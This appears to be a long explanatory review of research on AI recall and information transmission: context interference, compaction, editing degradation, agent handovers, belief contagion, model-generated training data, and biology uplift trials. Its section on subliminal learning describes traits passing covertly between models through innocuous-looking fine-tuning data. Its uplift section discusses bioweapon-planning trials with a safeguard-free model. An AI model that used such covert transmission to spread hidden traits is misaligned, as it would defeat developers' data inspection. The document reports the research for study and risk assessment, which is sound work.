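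With 200 or more values, a model asked for the latest ones tended to get either more than 85 per cent or less than 5 per cent of them right in a session. Chattaraj and Raj think that attention to the first value fades gradually as updates accumulate, whereas old and new values compete for the latest answer until one side dominates almost completely. This explanation fits how attention is calculated, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from patterns of right and wrong answers. Because results split so sharply between sessions, a hospital could get good results from a system on three long records and almost entirely wrong answers on the fourth.

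Both studies used models older than GPT-6 Astra, and Wang and Sun finished testing in May 2025. Eight-needle scores have improved so much since then that the exact percentages are probably out of date. It seems safer to rely on the finding that similar competitors harm recall beyond the effect of length alone.

### Confusion between similar items

Confusion here means answering from a similar but wrong item. Suppose a patient's record lists a dose of 10 milligrams in March, 7.5 in May and 5 in July, each correct when it was entered. If a model replies that the current dose is 10 milligrams, its answer is false even though the figure comes from an accurate record.

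Chattaraj and Raj sorted nearly 10,000 wrong answers about the latest value. Of these, 56 per cent were earlier values from the same category. In most of the rest, the model gave no value, and only 0.2 per cent of the wrong answers were invented values.

These errors are harder to catch than invented ones. A nurse who searches the record for an invented dose of 8 milligrams won't find it, but if she searches for 10 milligrams, she will find it and may not check the date. A link to the source could make her more confident in the wrong answer. Like hallucination, confusion lowers usable fidelity without lowering acceptance.

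Confusion between people could be worse, because a model might attach one patient's diagnosis to another's name. Values from the wrong category made up less than 1 per cent of errors in the experiment, but categories such as "visual art" and "tools" are easier to tell apart than two patients called J. Smith on the same ward. GPT-4.1's false pairings of names and facts suggest that this risk may also be greater in longer files.

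### Working without a long context

Much of this trouble comes from putting everything into the context window at once. A person with a question about a long report usually looks in the index. Belcak and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could work that way on 13 sets of tasks.

Six of the sets contained tasks that take many steps, such as repairing software or looking things up in Wikipedia. Normally every step stays in the context window, so the text keeps growing. The researchers instead had the model compact its history into a summary whenever it reached a given length. The model then continued from the original task and that summary. In the tightest version of most tests, compaction started at 12,000 tokens and the context could never exceed 16,000.

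Accuracy changed very little. Across all the settings, Claude's results ranged from 3.7 points below its score with the full history to 5.6 points above, and GPT's from 3.3 below to 4.4 above. Some of this variation is noise, since one test had only 89 tasks and each was worth more than a point. When the researchers compacted after every action on two of the sets, Claude did at least as well as before and GPT lost two to three points, even though the context in a typical task never grew beyond 7,000 to 9,000 tokens.

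The exception was FRAMES, a set of questions that each require facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. Both models lost 1.3 to 3.7 points of accuracy at every level of compaction. The loss was small, but it occurred in the task that depends most on keeping separate facts together.

For the other seven sets, which involved long texts, the researchers saved each text as a file that the model could search for words and read in passages of at most 8,000 characters. For example, a question about industries that had broken consumer law came with four documents totalling about 404,000 characters. The model searched for phrases like "infringement notices", picked out one report, and read 28 lines of it.

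Selective reading raised accuracy in nearly every case. On the needle-in-a-haystack test, Claude went from 60 to 100 per cent and GPT from 80 to 100. Some of the haystacks were about 500,000 tokens long, too long for Claude's 200,000-token window, which makes its improvement less impressive. A fairer test used 100 questions about real documents that do fit, averaging 100,000 tokens. Claude improved from 65 to 84 per cent on these questions, and GPT from 82 to 83. Selective reading therefore helps some models a lot, and it didn't hurt one that already read long texts well.

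Counting-Stars, another of the seven sets, comes closest to testing the problem of outdated values. Some of its texts give a wrong count and correct it later, and the model has to report the corrected figure. Search raised the share of questions answered completely correctly from 65 to 81 per cent for Claude and from 77 to 81 per cent for GPT.

Long contexts also cost more. Belcak and colleagues measured how fast three models with published weights generated text on rented hardware. Generating a token with a 256,000-token context cost 3.6 times as much as with a 16,000-token one for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times as much for Kimi K2.6, and 7 times as much for Qwen 3 Coder Next. The prices customers pay don't always reflect this difference. In March 2026, Willison noted that OpenAI charged extra for prompts above 272,000 tokens and Google for prompts above 200,000, while Anthropic had dropped its surcharge.

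The savings therefore depend on who is paying. At list prices, the tightest compaction cut the cost of one set of software repairs from $420 to $313 with Claude, but raised it from $168 to $203 with GPT because GPT had to write more. Belcak and colleagues estimate much larger savings for the two companies' models, but they assume that these models' running costs follow the same pattern as those of the three open models.

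### What summaries lose, and what long training windows cost

Belcak and colleagues accept that compaction destroys information. In their example, an agent watches a long series of coin tosses. Because its summary has limited room, the agent must eventually lose some of the results, and then it can't say how the fortieth toss came out. They propose saving the full record outside the context window, where the agent can look up any toss.

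Ordinary summaries were poor for this purpose because they give every fact similar space and dwell on whatever the record repeats. The best compactions were more like handover notes at the end of a shift. They kept the original task almost word for word, along with what the agent was doing, what it planned to do next, and whatever it would need to finish. Like any summary, though, they may leave out details that the author didn't expect to matter.

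Weaker models also lost more accuracy. All five downloadable models tested did worse on software repairs under the tightest token limit. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53 to 3.6 per cent, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room left for the work. With a limit of 48,000 tokens, none of the five lost more than four percentage points.

AI companies have started to keep the full record as well as the summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details such as why a fix failed. In Codex, its programming tool, Astra can now keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows for anything the notes missed. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5 improves its work by using its own notes. These methods deal with losses within one task, but errors can build up in other ways when agents pass summaries to one another.

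Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, raise a different problem with the length of training texts. If the answer is usually somewhere in the text in front of a model, training puts less pressure on the model to store the answer in its weights. The researchers trained small models, with 20 million to 750 million weights, on the same 10 billion tokens of books cut into pieces of different lengths. Scores on general questions peaked with pieces of around 2,000 tokens and declined with longer ones.

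Uzunoglu and colleagues also fine-tuned larger models, with up to 14 billion weights, on questions accompanied by eight documents. When all eight were relevant, the models got better at using helpful documents. But they did worse without any documents, and were more easily misled by documents that supported a wrong answer. The researchers call this "context addiction".

This is compatible with the work of Belcak and colleagues, who studied how people use finished models, and if anything it is another reason to doubt that longer is always better. But it also shows a weakness in replacing long contexts with search. A model that searches also depends on the text it finds, and one trained to rely on that text may repeat an outdated leaflet even if its weights contain the right dose. The models in these experiments were much smaller than Claude or GPT, so the size of the effect in leading systems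 is unknown.

### Whose work the limits slow down

The length of a text now does very little to protect what is in it. Most of a leaked archive of a million emails used to go unread because it was too long, but a model with a search tool can look up one person's name and read the few lines around it. The same ability lets a small clinic ask questions about a manual that nobody there has time to read. In both cases it helps to know which words to look for. Belcak and colleagues attributed their perfect needle scores partly to words shared by the question and the hidden sentence.

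Interference probably hinders useful work more than harmful work. Nurses, pharmacists and accountants usually need the current figure, but the lethal dose of a poison doesn't change from month to month, so a poisoner can rely on an old source. Interference also hinders some harmful work, such as when a stalker searches years of messages for a victim's present address, or a thief tries to work out which of several stolen passwords still works.

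Search only partly solves this problem, because looking up a drug in a patient's record may return every dose the patient has ever had. The model then has to choose among ten similar entries, which is easier in a short text than in a long one, but it can still confuse them. The hospital can reduce this risk by dating each entry and moving old ones to a separate file. A thief has to work with the files as they are, although a well-kept record is easier for the thief to use too.

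Compaction can slow any long project, good or bad, and notes and searchable records remove much of that obstacle. They also remove an accidental protection. If a summary leaves out a patient's name, whoever works from the summary later won't see it, but they could still find it in a searchable record of the whole conversation until someone deletes it.

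## Experiments on passing information between AI systems

A computer can check an exact copy without understanding it. A formula turns the whole file into a short string of characters called a hash, and changing even one letter almost certainly changes the hash. If a clinic's copy of a vaccine leaflet has the same hash as the manufacturer's, the two files are almost certainly identical. This check doesn't work for a summary or translation, because its wording is meant to differ from the original's. Someone has to compare the meanings instead, which a reader who has only the summary can't do.

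AI agents pass each other a lot of rewritten text, such as summaries, edited files and notes on unfinished work. Researchers measure what gets lost by setting up chains in which each participant sees only the previous one's output. Other experiments put agents in networks and count how many end up accepting a claim. The chain experiments measure usable fidelity in the reproduction-number formula, and the network experiments measure contacts and acceptance.

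### People leaving messages for people

In 1932, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced chain experiments, in which one person reads a text and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. Theories of such chains predict that the content drifts towards what the participants already expect. Mistakes that fit those expectations, such as storing a vaccine in the freezer, should therefore become more common along the chain.

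A chain of people can also gain knowledge. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021), 80 people played ten unfamiliar video games in ten chains of eight. Each player had two lives per game and then left a message for the next player. Part of each player's pay depended on how well the next player did.

The first players in the chains won almost 20 levels on average across the ten games, and each later generation won about 1.5 more. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average person who played alone with unlimited lives, and needed about as many lives. The typical message grew from two sentences to six.

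This experiment combined rewriting with exact copying. The text box already contained the message the player had received, so the old wording stayed unless someone changed it. About 80 per cent of the changes were additions, and the players who did well made more of them. When a weak player failed the first level of a game that the previous player had finished, the next player could often finish the game because the advice was still in the message.

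### Retelling and translating

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with six older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. They started with 20 human-written texts and told every model in a chain to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. At each step they measured the text's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language).

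Perez and colleagues tested whether different texts end up alike by fitting a straight line relating each property's final value to its initial value. As an invented example, suppose the final length is 600 characters plus a quarter of the initial length. A text of 400 characters then ends at 700, and one of 1,600 ends at 1,000. Further chains would bring both closer to 800, which the formula leaves unchanged (600 + 800 ÷ 4 = 800). Perez and colleagues call this value an attractor. An attractor is stronger when the final value depends less on the initial one.

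Attractors were strongest when the models had the most freedom, such as when continuing a text, and weakest when they only had to rephrase it. Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero. On average, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter and GPT-4o mini made them longer. The result of a single step did not reliably predict the result of the whole chain. In one comparison, a Mistral model's texts were less toxic than a Llama model's after one step, but much more toxic after nine.

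None of these measurements shows whether the facts stayed the same, since a leaflet can keep its length and tone while the storage temperature it states changes. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) did check the facts. They had two small models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, translate each of 450 English passages from news, books and film scripts into another language and back 100 times.

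One news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After the item had been translated into Thai and back ten times, it described a bus that was fined $50,000 over a fallen rock. After 100 times, it described a small car that received $50,000 in compensation following an accident and an explosion. The number 50,000 remained throughout, but it had changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation, and a reader who saw only the last version would have no reason to doubt it.

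On the news articles, facts disappeared roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French. Alternating between the two models did slightly worse than using either alone through French, and through Thai it did better than the weaker model but worse than the stronger one. Tighter instructions and less randomness in word choice both reduced the loss.

Instructions to be accurate can also make a chain of AI systems preserve a message better than it would in ordinary use. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 studies of simulated AI societies, describes a telephone game in which researchers told 15 agents to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". When the auditors repeated the game without that phrase, the meaning drifted significantly faster. People who ask a chatbot to make a text shorter or livelier don't usually ask for accuracy as well, so their rewrites may lose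 more than experiments with that instruction suggest.

### Editing a document twenty times

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models, including the leading ones of spring 2026, on tasks closer to office work. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, from accounting to crystallography and music notation. The models edit real documents of a few thousand tokens each and also receive 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that they don't need for the task.

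Such work is hard to mark automatically because there are many good ways to edit a document. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by using edits that a second edit can undo. For example, a model might have to split an organisation's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense and then, in a new session, merge them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. Ten of these round trips make 20 edits.

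A program written for each field then compares the content of the two versions. In a recipe, 0.2 kilograms of butter counts the same as 200 grams, but changing 200 grams to 800 lowers the score a lot.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
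| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

After 20 edits, the three best models had lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was half. Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models kept it essentially intact. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept content essentially intact in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better with code and highly structured files than with prose. One likely reason is that developers can train models more easily on tasks where a program can check the answer. If so, a working program, whether it repairs a security flaw or exploits one, should survive repeated AI editing better than written instructions.

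A model that kept 99 per cent of the content at every edit would have 82 per cent left after 20 edits (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), which is close to Gemini's score. But the losses weren't spread evenly. About 80 per cent of the total loss came from occasional round trips that each lowered the score by 10 points or more. Gemini made at least one such error in 38 per cent of its runs, and GPT-5.4 in 55 per cent. Someone who checks only the first few edits and finds no errors could therefore easily miss a later one that badly damages the document.

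Weaker models did damage mostly by deleting content, while the best models did it mostly by keeping content but getting it wrong, which is harder to notice.

Longer documents degraded more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 60 on documents of 10,000 tokens. Removing the unneeded files raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits, the losses slowed but never stopped, and GPT-5.4 ended at 59.

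Four GPT models did about six points worse on average when given tools, even though a program can change one line of a file and leave every other line exactly as it was. GPT-5.4 lost only three points, and it used code for its edits far more often than GPT-4.1, the oldest of the four. But it still wrote out files itself about half the time, which gives up the advantage of exact copying. The tools were basic, and a system designed for editing might do better.

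DELEGATE-52 is a harsh test in some ways. Many of its edits reorganise the whole document, which is harder for models than making local changes, and the model can't look back at the original, whereas someone in an office might keep a backup. Models are also improving fast. GPT-5.4 came out 16 months after the version of GPT-4o in the test and scored nearly five times as high, so the models of late 2026 probably lose less than a quarter of a document's content.

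### Handing over unfinished work

An edited document starts out complete, but an agent that hands over unfinished work has to write down what it has learned so far, and it may not know which of its observations matter. Liu (2026) studied this in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, using 56 small text games with hidden rules.

In one game, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the dials are set correctly and the agent has first made one other move. The agent has to learn all this by trial and error. It earns between 0 and 5 marks per life. The layout changes with each life, so memorising a sequence of moves doesn't help, but the rules stay the same and fit into 300 characters. One fairly weak model reached the goal in 96 per cent of lives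 when it had the rules and in less than 1 per cent when it didn't.

Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain left the next one a note of at most 300 characters. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2.21 marks with no information. In the later lives, it averaged 4.57 with its whole history and 4.12 in the chain. The history therefore added 2.36 marks, and the chain lost about 0.45 of them, or 19 per cent. All six models lost part of this gain in the chain, and the largest loss was 48 per cent. After eight generations, most of the chains had reached about the level that a single agent reaches in four lives.

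To find the cause, Liu changed one feature of the chain at a time on the ten games where each model lost the most. These are the average marks for GPT-6.1 Sol in lives five to eight:

| What the next player has | What the note's writer can read | Marks out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The full record of every life so far | 3.47 |
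| The full record of every earlier life | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of playing every life | No note | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as the agent that had played every life, so changing the agent did not itself reduce performance. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. When the writer could read the full record, a note of the same length recovered 70 per cent of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, recovered only 40 per cent, apparently because it was worse at summarising a long record.

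The notes help explain this. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note did too 89 per cent of the time, but when a rule was missing, the next note supplied it only 14 per cent of the time. The chain therefore preserved conclusions well but was poor at reaching new ones. It lost almost no marks in games that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve alone within two lives, but about one mark in games that took the single agent more than four lives or that it never solved.

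The same thing could happen with a clinic's vaccine fridge that gets too warm only when a delivery arrives on a hot day. Each shift leaves a short note about one warm reading and a guess at the cause. Every guess is wrong because nobody has seen more than one, and the next shift discards the details. A person or an AI system with the full temperature log and delivery times could probably spot the pattern quickly.

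Liu told the writers to revise the note they had inherited, to record their evidence, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, but these instructions hardly helped. Giving them more space did help. With 1,500 characters, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 1.65 to 3.83. Longer notes can include raw observations as well as conclusions, so they partially substitute for the original record. Keeping that record therefore matters more than keeping the same agent on the job. Computers can keep the record easily because it only needs to be copied exactly.

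It is unclear whether people would lose as much in these games. Tessler and colleagues' players kept up with individuals who had unlimited lives, but those players replayed the same levels, so they could pass on a route as well as a rule. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes a similar experiment with simulated learners, whose chains improved over ten generations in every game they hadn't mastered at the start. Some chains got worse when a game had two good strategies and the message described only one, because later players stopped exploring the other. Liu's games are also small and artificial, and the loss may be much larger or smaller in real work.

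### When agents believe each other

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured how many endorsements an agent needs before it accepts a claim. They gave a model a forecast, such as 22 degrees in Boston the next day, told it how many of its ten peers had already accepted the forecast, and had it adopt or decline the forecast itself.

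The threshold was the number of peer endorsements that gave a 50 per cent chance of adoption. For a plausible forecast, it was 3 if the peers were experts and 9.4 if they were unreliable. Less plausible forecasts needed more endorsements. Agents instructed to be credulous accepted a claim after one endorsement, while those instructed to be highly sceptical never accepted it.

Sociologists call this complex contagion, in which people need to hear something from several others before they accept it. In simple contagion, as with flu, a single contact can be enough. The reproduction-number formula treats acceptance as a fixed share of contacts, so it fits simple contagion better. With a threshold, a claim can die out when only one agent holds it but spread widely in a group where several already do.

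The shape of the network affects how far a claim spreads. Banerjee and Moghaddas linked 30 agents in two ways, keeping the average number of neighbours the same. In the clustered networks, an agent's neighbours were mostly neighbours of each other. In the random networks, any two agents could be linked. For claims near the limit of what the agents would believe, an average of 67% of agents ended up believing the claim in the clustered networks, compared with 43% in the random ones. Clustering helps such claims spread because several of an agent's neighbours are likely to believe the claim at the same time, which gives the agent the repeated endorsements it needs.

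The researchers then added agents that never gave up the claim. They raised the share of these agents until the whole group agreed, then lowered it to zero. The group kept believing the claim, even when it was implausible and had taken a large share of these agents to establish. If agents in real use behaved this way, withdrawing an outdated leaflet wouldn't be enough to correct a wrong dose, because the agents would keep citing each other.

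There are good reasons to doubt that they would. The two models had only 3 and 7 billion weights. The claims were forecasts that no model could check, whereas an agent can look up a drug dose. The standard instructions also told each agent that it tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, unless the claim is clearly false, which comes close to telling the agents how the experiment should turn out.

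*The PIMMUR Principles* criticises experiments that simply tell agents how many peers hold an opinion. When its researchers repeated one of these experiments but had the agents discuss the question instead, the tendency to follow the herd shrank, and in some versions disappeared. In another replication, they removed an instruction to show confirmation bias, and the share of agents believing a fake news story fell from 56 to 33 per cent. Clustering should help any claim that agents accept only after several endorsements, but it is much less certain that leading models need several endorsements in ordinary conversation.

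If ten instances of a model copy the same wrong dosage exactly from a leaflet, an agent that counts endorsements will count ten, even though they all come from one source.

### How many links a network should have

More links between agents let them compare answers but also expose more agents to each mistake. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) worked out when a network can be both accurate and resistant to the spread of errors.

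In their example, 32 agents each have a 65 per cent chance of being right on their own. If every agent takes a majority vote among itself and its neighbours, it needs 16 neighbours to be right 90 per cent of the time. The reproduction number of an error is the number of neighbours, times the average number of exposures per link, times the chance that an exposed agent adopts the error:

- If one in three adopts it: 16 × 0.12 × 1/3 = 0.64, so the error dies out
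- If two in three adopt it: 16 × 0.12 × 2/3 = 1.28, so the error spreads

In the second case, any network with few enough links to stop the error has too few for an accurate vote. The calculation assumes that each new link adds communication. If agents instead divide a fixed amount of communication among their neighbours, extra links don't raise the reproduction number. The calculation also assumes that the agents make independent mistakes, which copies of one model often don't.

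Niu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with six agents running Grok 4.3, one of which started with a false answer. As the number of neighbours connected to that agent rose from two to four and then five, the average number that accepted the false answer at the first step rose from 0.67 to 1.33 and then 1.67, which is a third of the exposed agents each time. This proportion was built into the design, because the agents were told that the neighbour's answer was 80 per cent reliable, and two of the six had private sources less reliable than that. Grok followed the more reliable source in every case, so the experiment confirms that more links mean more exposure, but it doesn't measure how readily Grok accepts false answers.

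Networks with few links can also be slow to agree. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents playing a game in which pairs score when they choose the same word. Because running a language model for every choice would have cost too much, they used tables of how likely each of four models was to choose a word, given its last five rounds.

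Agreement took up to 12 times as long when each agent had only four neighbours as when any agent could meet any other. QwQ-32B had the biggest delays, but most of the delay disappeared with 16 neighbours. Llama 3.1 70B agents didn't follow the pattern consistently, and for some words they agreed faster in sparse networks.

The network seldom changed which word won. In one exception, GPT-4o agents that had to choose between "she" and "he" nearly always settled on "she" when everyone could meet, but usually on "he" in the sparsest networks. Neither word is right or wrong in this game, so the result applies most directly to things like shared terms and formats, for example when a hospital network settles on one of two names for a drug.

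### AI text as training data

Text that AI systems write can also become training data for later models. Banerjee and Moghaddas cite an estimate that AI systems wrote or helped write roughly a third of newly published web text. Perez and colleagues note that when researchers train each model on the previous model's output, the models sometimes collapse towards the most likely outputs and lose rarer material.

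Chance alone can cause some of this loss. Suppose that one in a thousand of a model's sentences mentions a rare drug interaction, and that a developer trains the next model only on 1,000 sentences drawn at random from that model's output. The chance that none of them mentions the interaction is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. In that case, the next model can't learn about the interaction or pass it on. Keeping the original human-written text helps here too, because a developer who includes it in the training data gives every new model another chance to learn the fact.

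*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) models a loop in which people get information from AI systems and from each other, and the AI systems train on what people circulate. Errors die out only if a single amplification factor is below 1. Suppose, in a simple version of the model, that people get half their information from AI and that sharing among people multiplies errors by 1.4. Together, the two sources multiply errors by 1.2 (0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 1). If people catch a fifth of the errors, the factor is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, and the errors slowly die out. If they catch only a tenth, the factor is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and the errors grow.

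Small differences in how carefully people check things could therefore matter a great deal. But Bos and Bosi don't measure any of these quantities, so the model doesn't show whether the real factor is above or below 1.

Training data can also transmit a trait that no reader would find in it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed one model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers it produced. The second model sometimes chose cats when asked for its favourite animal.

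The effect occurs between models that come from the same initial weights, so it can pass information between far fewer models than ordinary text can. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Another group reproduced it in a small Gemma model.

The 2026 follow-up attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. If that is right, developers who train all of a model's weights may have less reason to worry about the effect. It is hard to tell whether this explains the GPT results, because OpenAI gives no details of how its fine-tuning service works.

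A liking for cats is also much simpler than a drug dose or a laboratory procedure. Someone who wants a model to learn a fact can put it in the training text, where anyone who inspects the data can find it. Subliminal learning is more of a concern for developers who train a new model on an older one's output and assume that removing the objectionable sentences is enough.

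## Trials of whether AI's recall changes what people can do

A person can receive accurate information and still be unable to act on it. After a power cut, a clinic worker who asks a chatbot whether to throw away vaccine vials has to mention how warm the fridge got and for how long. The worker then has to understand the reply, notice if it is wrong, and carry it out. If any of these steps fails, the worker may throw away good vials even though the model has every relevant fact in its weights.

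An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI model improves what people can do. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, so that the two groups are about equally able on average. The comparison group shows how well people do without the model. It normally keeps ordinary internet access, because people already have search engines. Graders then score the results without knowing which group produced them. Suppose 60 of 100 clinic workers with a chatbot make the right decision about the vials, compared with 45 of 100 who have only a search engine. The uplift is 15 percentage points, or a third more correct decisions.

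### From written plans to laboratory work

In the first biology trials, people mostly wrote plans or looked for information. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials of this kind showed notable uplift and contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety rules. But one unusually able participant can change the result in groups this small, and a plan that scores well may fail in a laboratory.

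For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The trial ran in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked on five tasks that stood in for the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. Two couriers mixed the samples from both groups so that the staff who scored them couldn't tell which group each sample came from.

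The main measure was whether someone completed all three central tasks. Four people with models did so, and five without.

| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption when the researchers planned the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.24 to 2.62. The data therefore fit a large reduction in success about as well as they fit a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few people succeeding, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

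The models appeared to help more on narrower measures. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the tasks, the group with models did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis of all the tasks combined, which they added later, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single figure from the trial, though an added analysis deserves less weight than a planned one.

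Modest help with single steps can add up over a long procedure. Suppose a project has ten steps, people get one try at each, and a model raises the chance of success at each step from 50 to 60 per cent. The chance of completing all ten rises about sixfold, from about 0.1 per cent (0.5¹⁰) to 0.6 per cent (0.6¹⁰), but more than 99 attempts in 100 still fail. In a trial with 77 people in each group, most likely nobody in either group would finish.

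### What held the novices back

The work was difficult partly because it required physical skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations show things like what healthy cells look like better than text does. Such skill, learned by watching and practising, is often called tacit knowledge.

Outside the trial, a beginner would also have to obtain materials and equipment, since nobody would provide a fully equipped and stocked laboratory. But someone with a real purpose might work for longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help, which the trial's rules forbade. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more.

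Wrong advice from the models was a third obstacle, and a larger one than it first seemed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the central tasks. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. By the original count, 56 of the 77 people with models had requested the right materials. Since only 12 of them finished the task, poor hands-on technique seemed to explain most of the failures.

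But many of the 56 had requested several options, of which only some were right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right materials and method in their final attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded at the hands-on stage, which is 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent of all 56. Those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway, so 41 per cent may be too high. The recount covers only the group with models, so it doesn't show how far they would have outperformed the internet group if the advice had been right.

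Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had models came to think the models were helping them less, while participants without models became more convinced that one would have helped.

People who used the models heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells than people who used them lightly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, although a model might have spotted a problem in one. Beginners often don't know which details are worth showing or what to ask next.

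### Tasks that need only a computer

Zhang and colleagues left out hands-on work. They gave novices eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields like English and philosophy alternated between working with and without models. Another 47, who could program, typically did a single task, either with or without models. Assignment to the two conditions was only partly random, and participants knew which condition they were in.

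Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (range 2.63 to 6.87). On a test of troubleshooting in virology, novices with models scored 27.7 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for novices without them and 22.2 per cent for experts. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison slightly favours the novices.

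The best model alone often outscored novices who could consult several models. On a molecular biology test, it scored 49.2 per cent and they scored 25.3. Most of the novices tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. But without a background in the subject, they could easily reject a right answer or settle on a wrong one. Novices with models outscored the best model on one very hard general test, but a few participants had found its questions online.

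One of the eight sets comes close to isolating the value of recall, because everyone working on it received the published paper explaining the method they needed. Novices without models scored 58.2 per cent and those with models 53.4, effectively a tie. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper spared participants the searching that a model would have helped with. This fits the idea that a model's memory is most useful to people who lack the right source. The evidence is rather weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions to participants, and some models refused to answer. Elsewhere in the study, models did more than find facts; they also helped people correct major mistakes.

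Models made people more confident as well as more accurate. When participants said they were 100 per cent sure, those with models were right about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for those without.

### Newer models and better-trained users

The models in both studies date mainly from the first half of 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. A null result for the older models therefore can't establish what effect newer ones would have, especially if bad advice caused many of the failures.

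Tests of models alone also point to progress. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology test questions are no longer very informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks thought most relevant to real risks. But good test scores were also why many people expected a large effect in the laboratory trial. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that tests built from the tidy images in scientific papers may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday laboratory work.

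Developers have run small trials of newer models with more skilled users. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a virus. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The protocols averaged 6.6 of these errors with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group.

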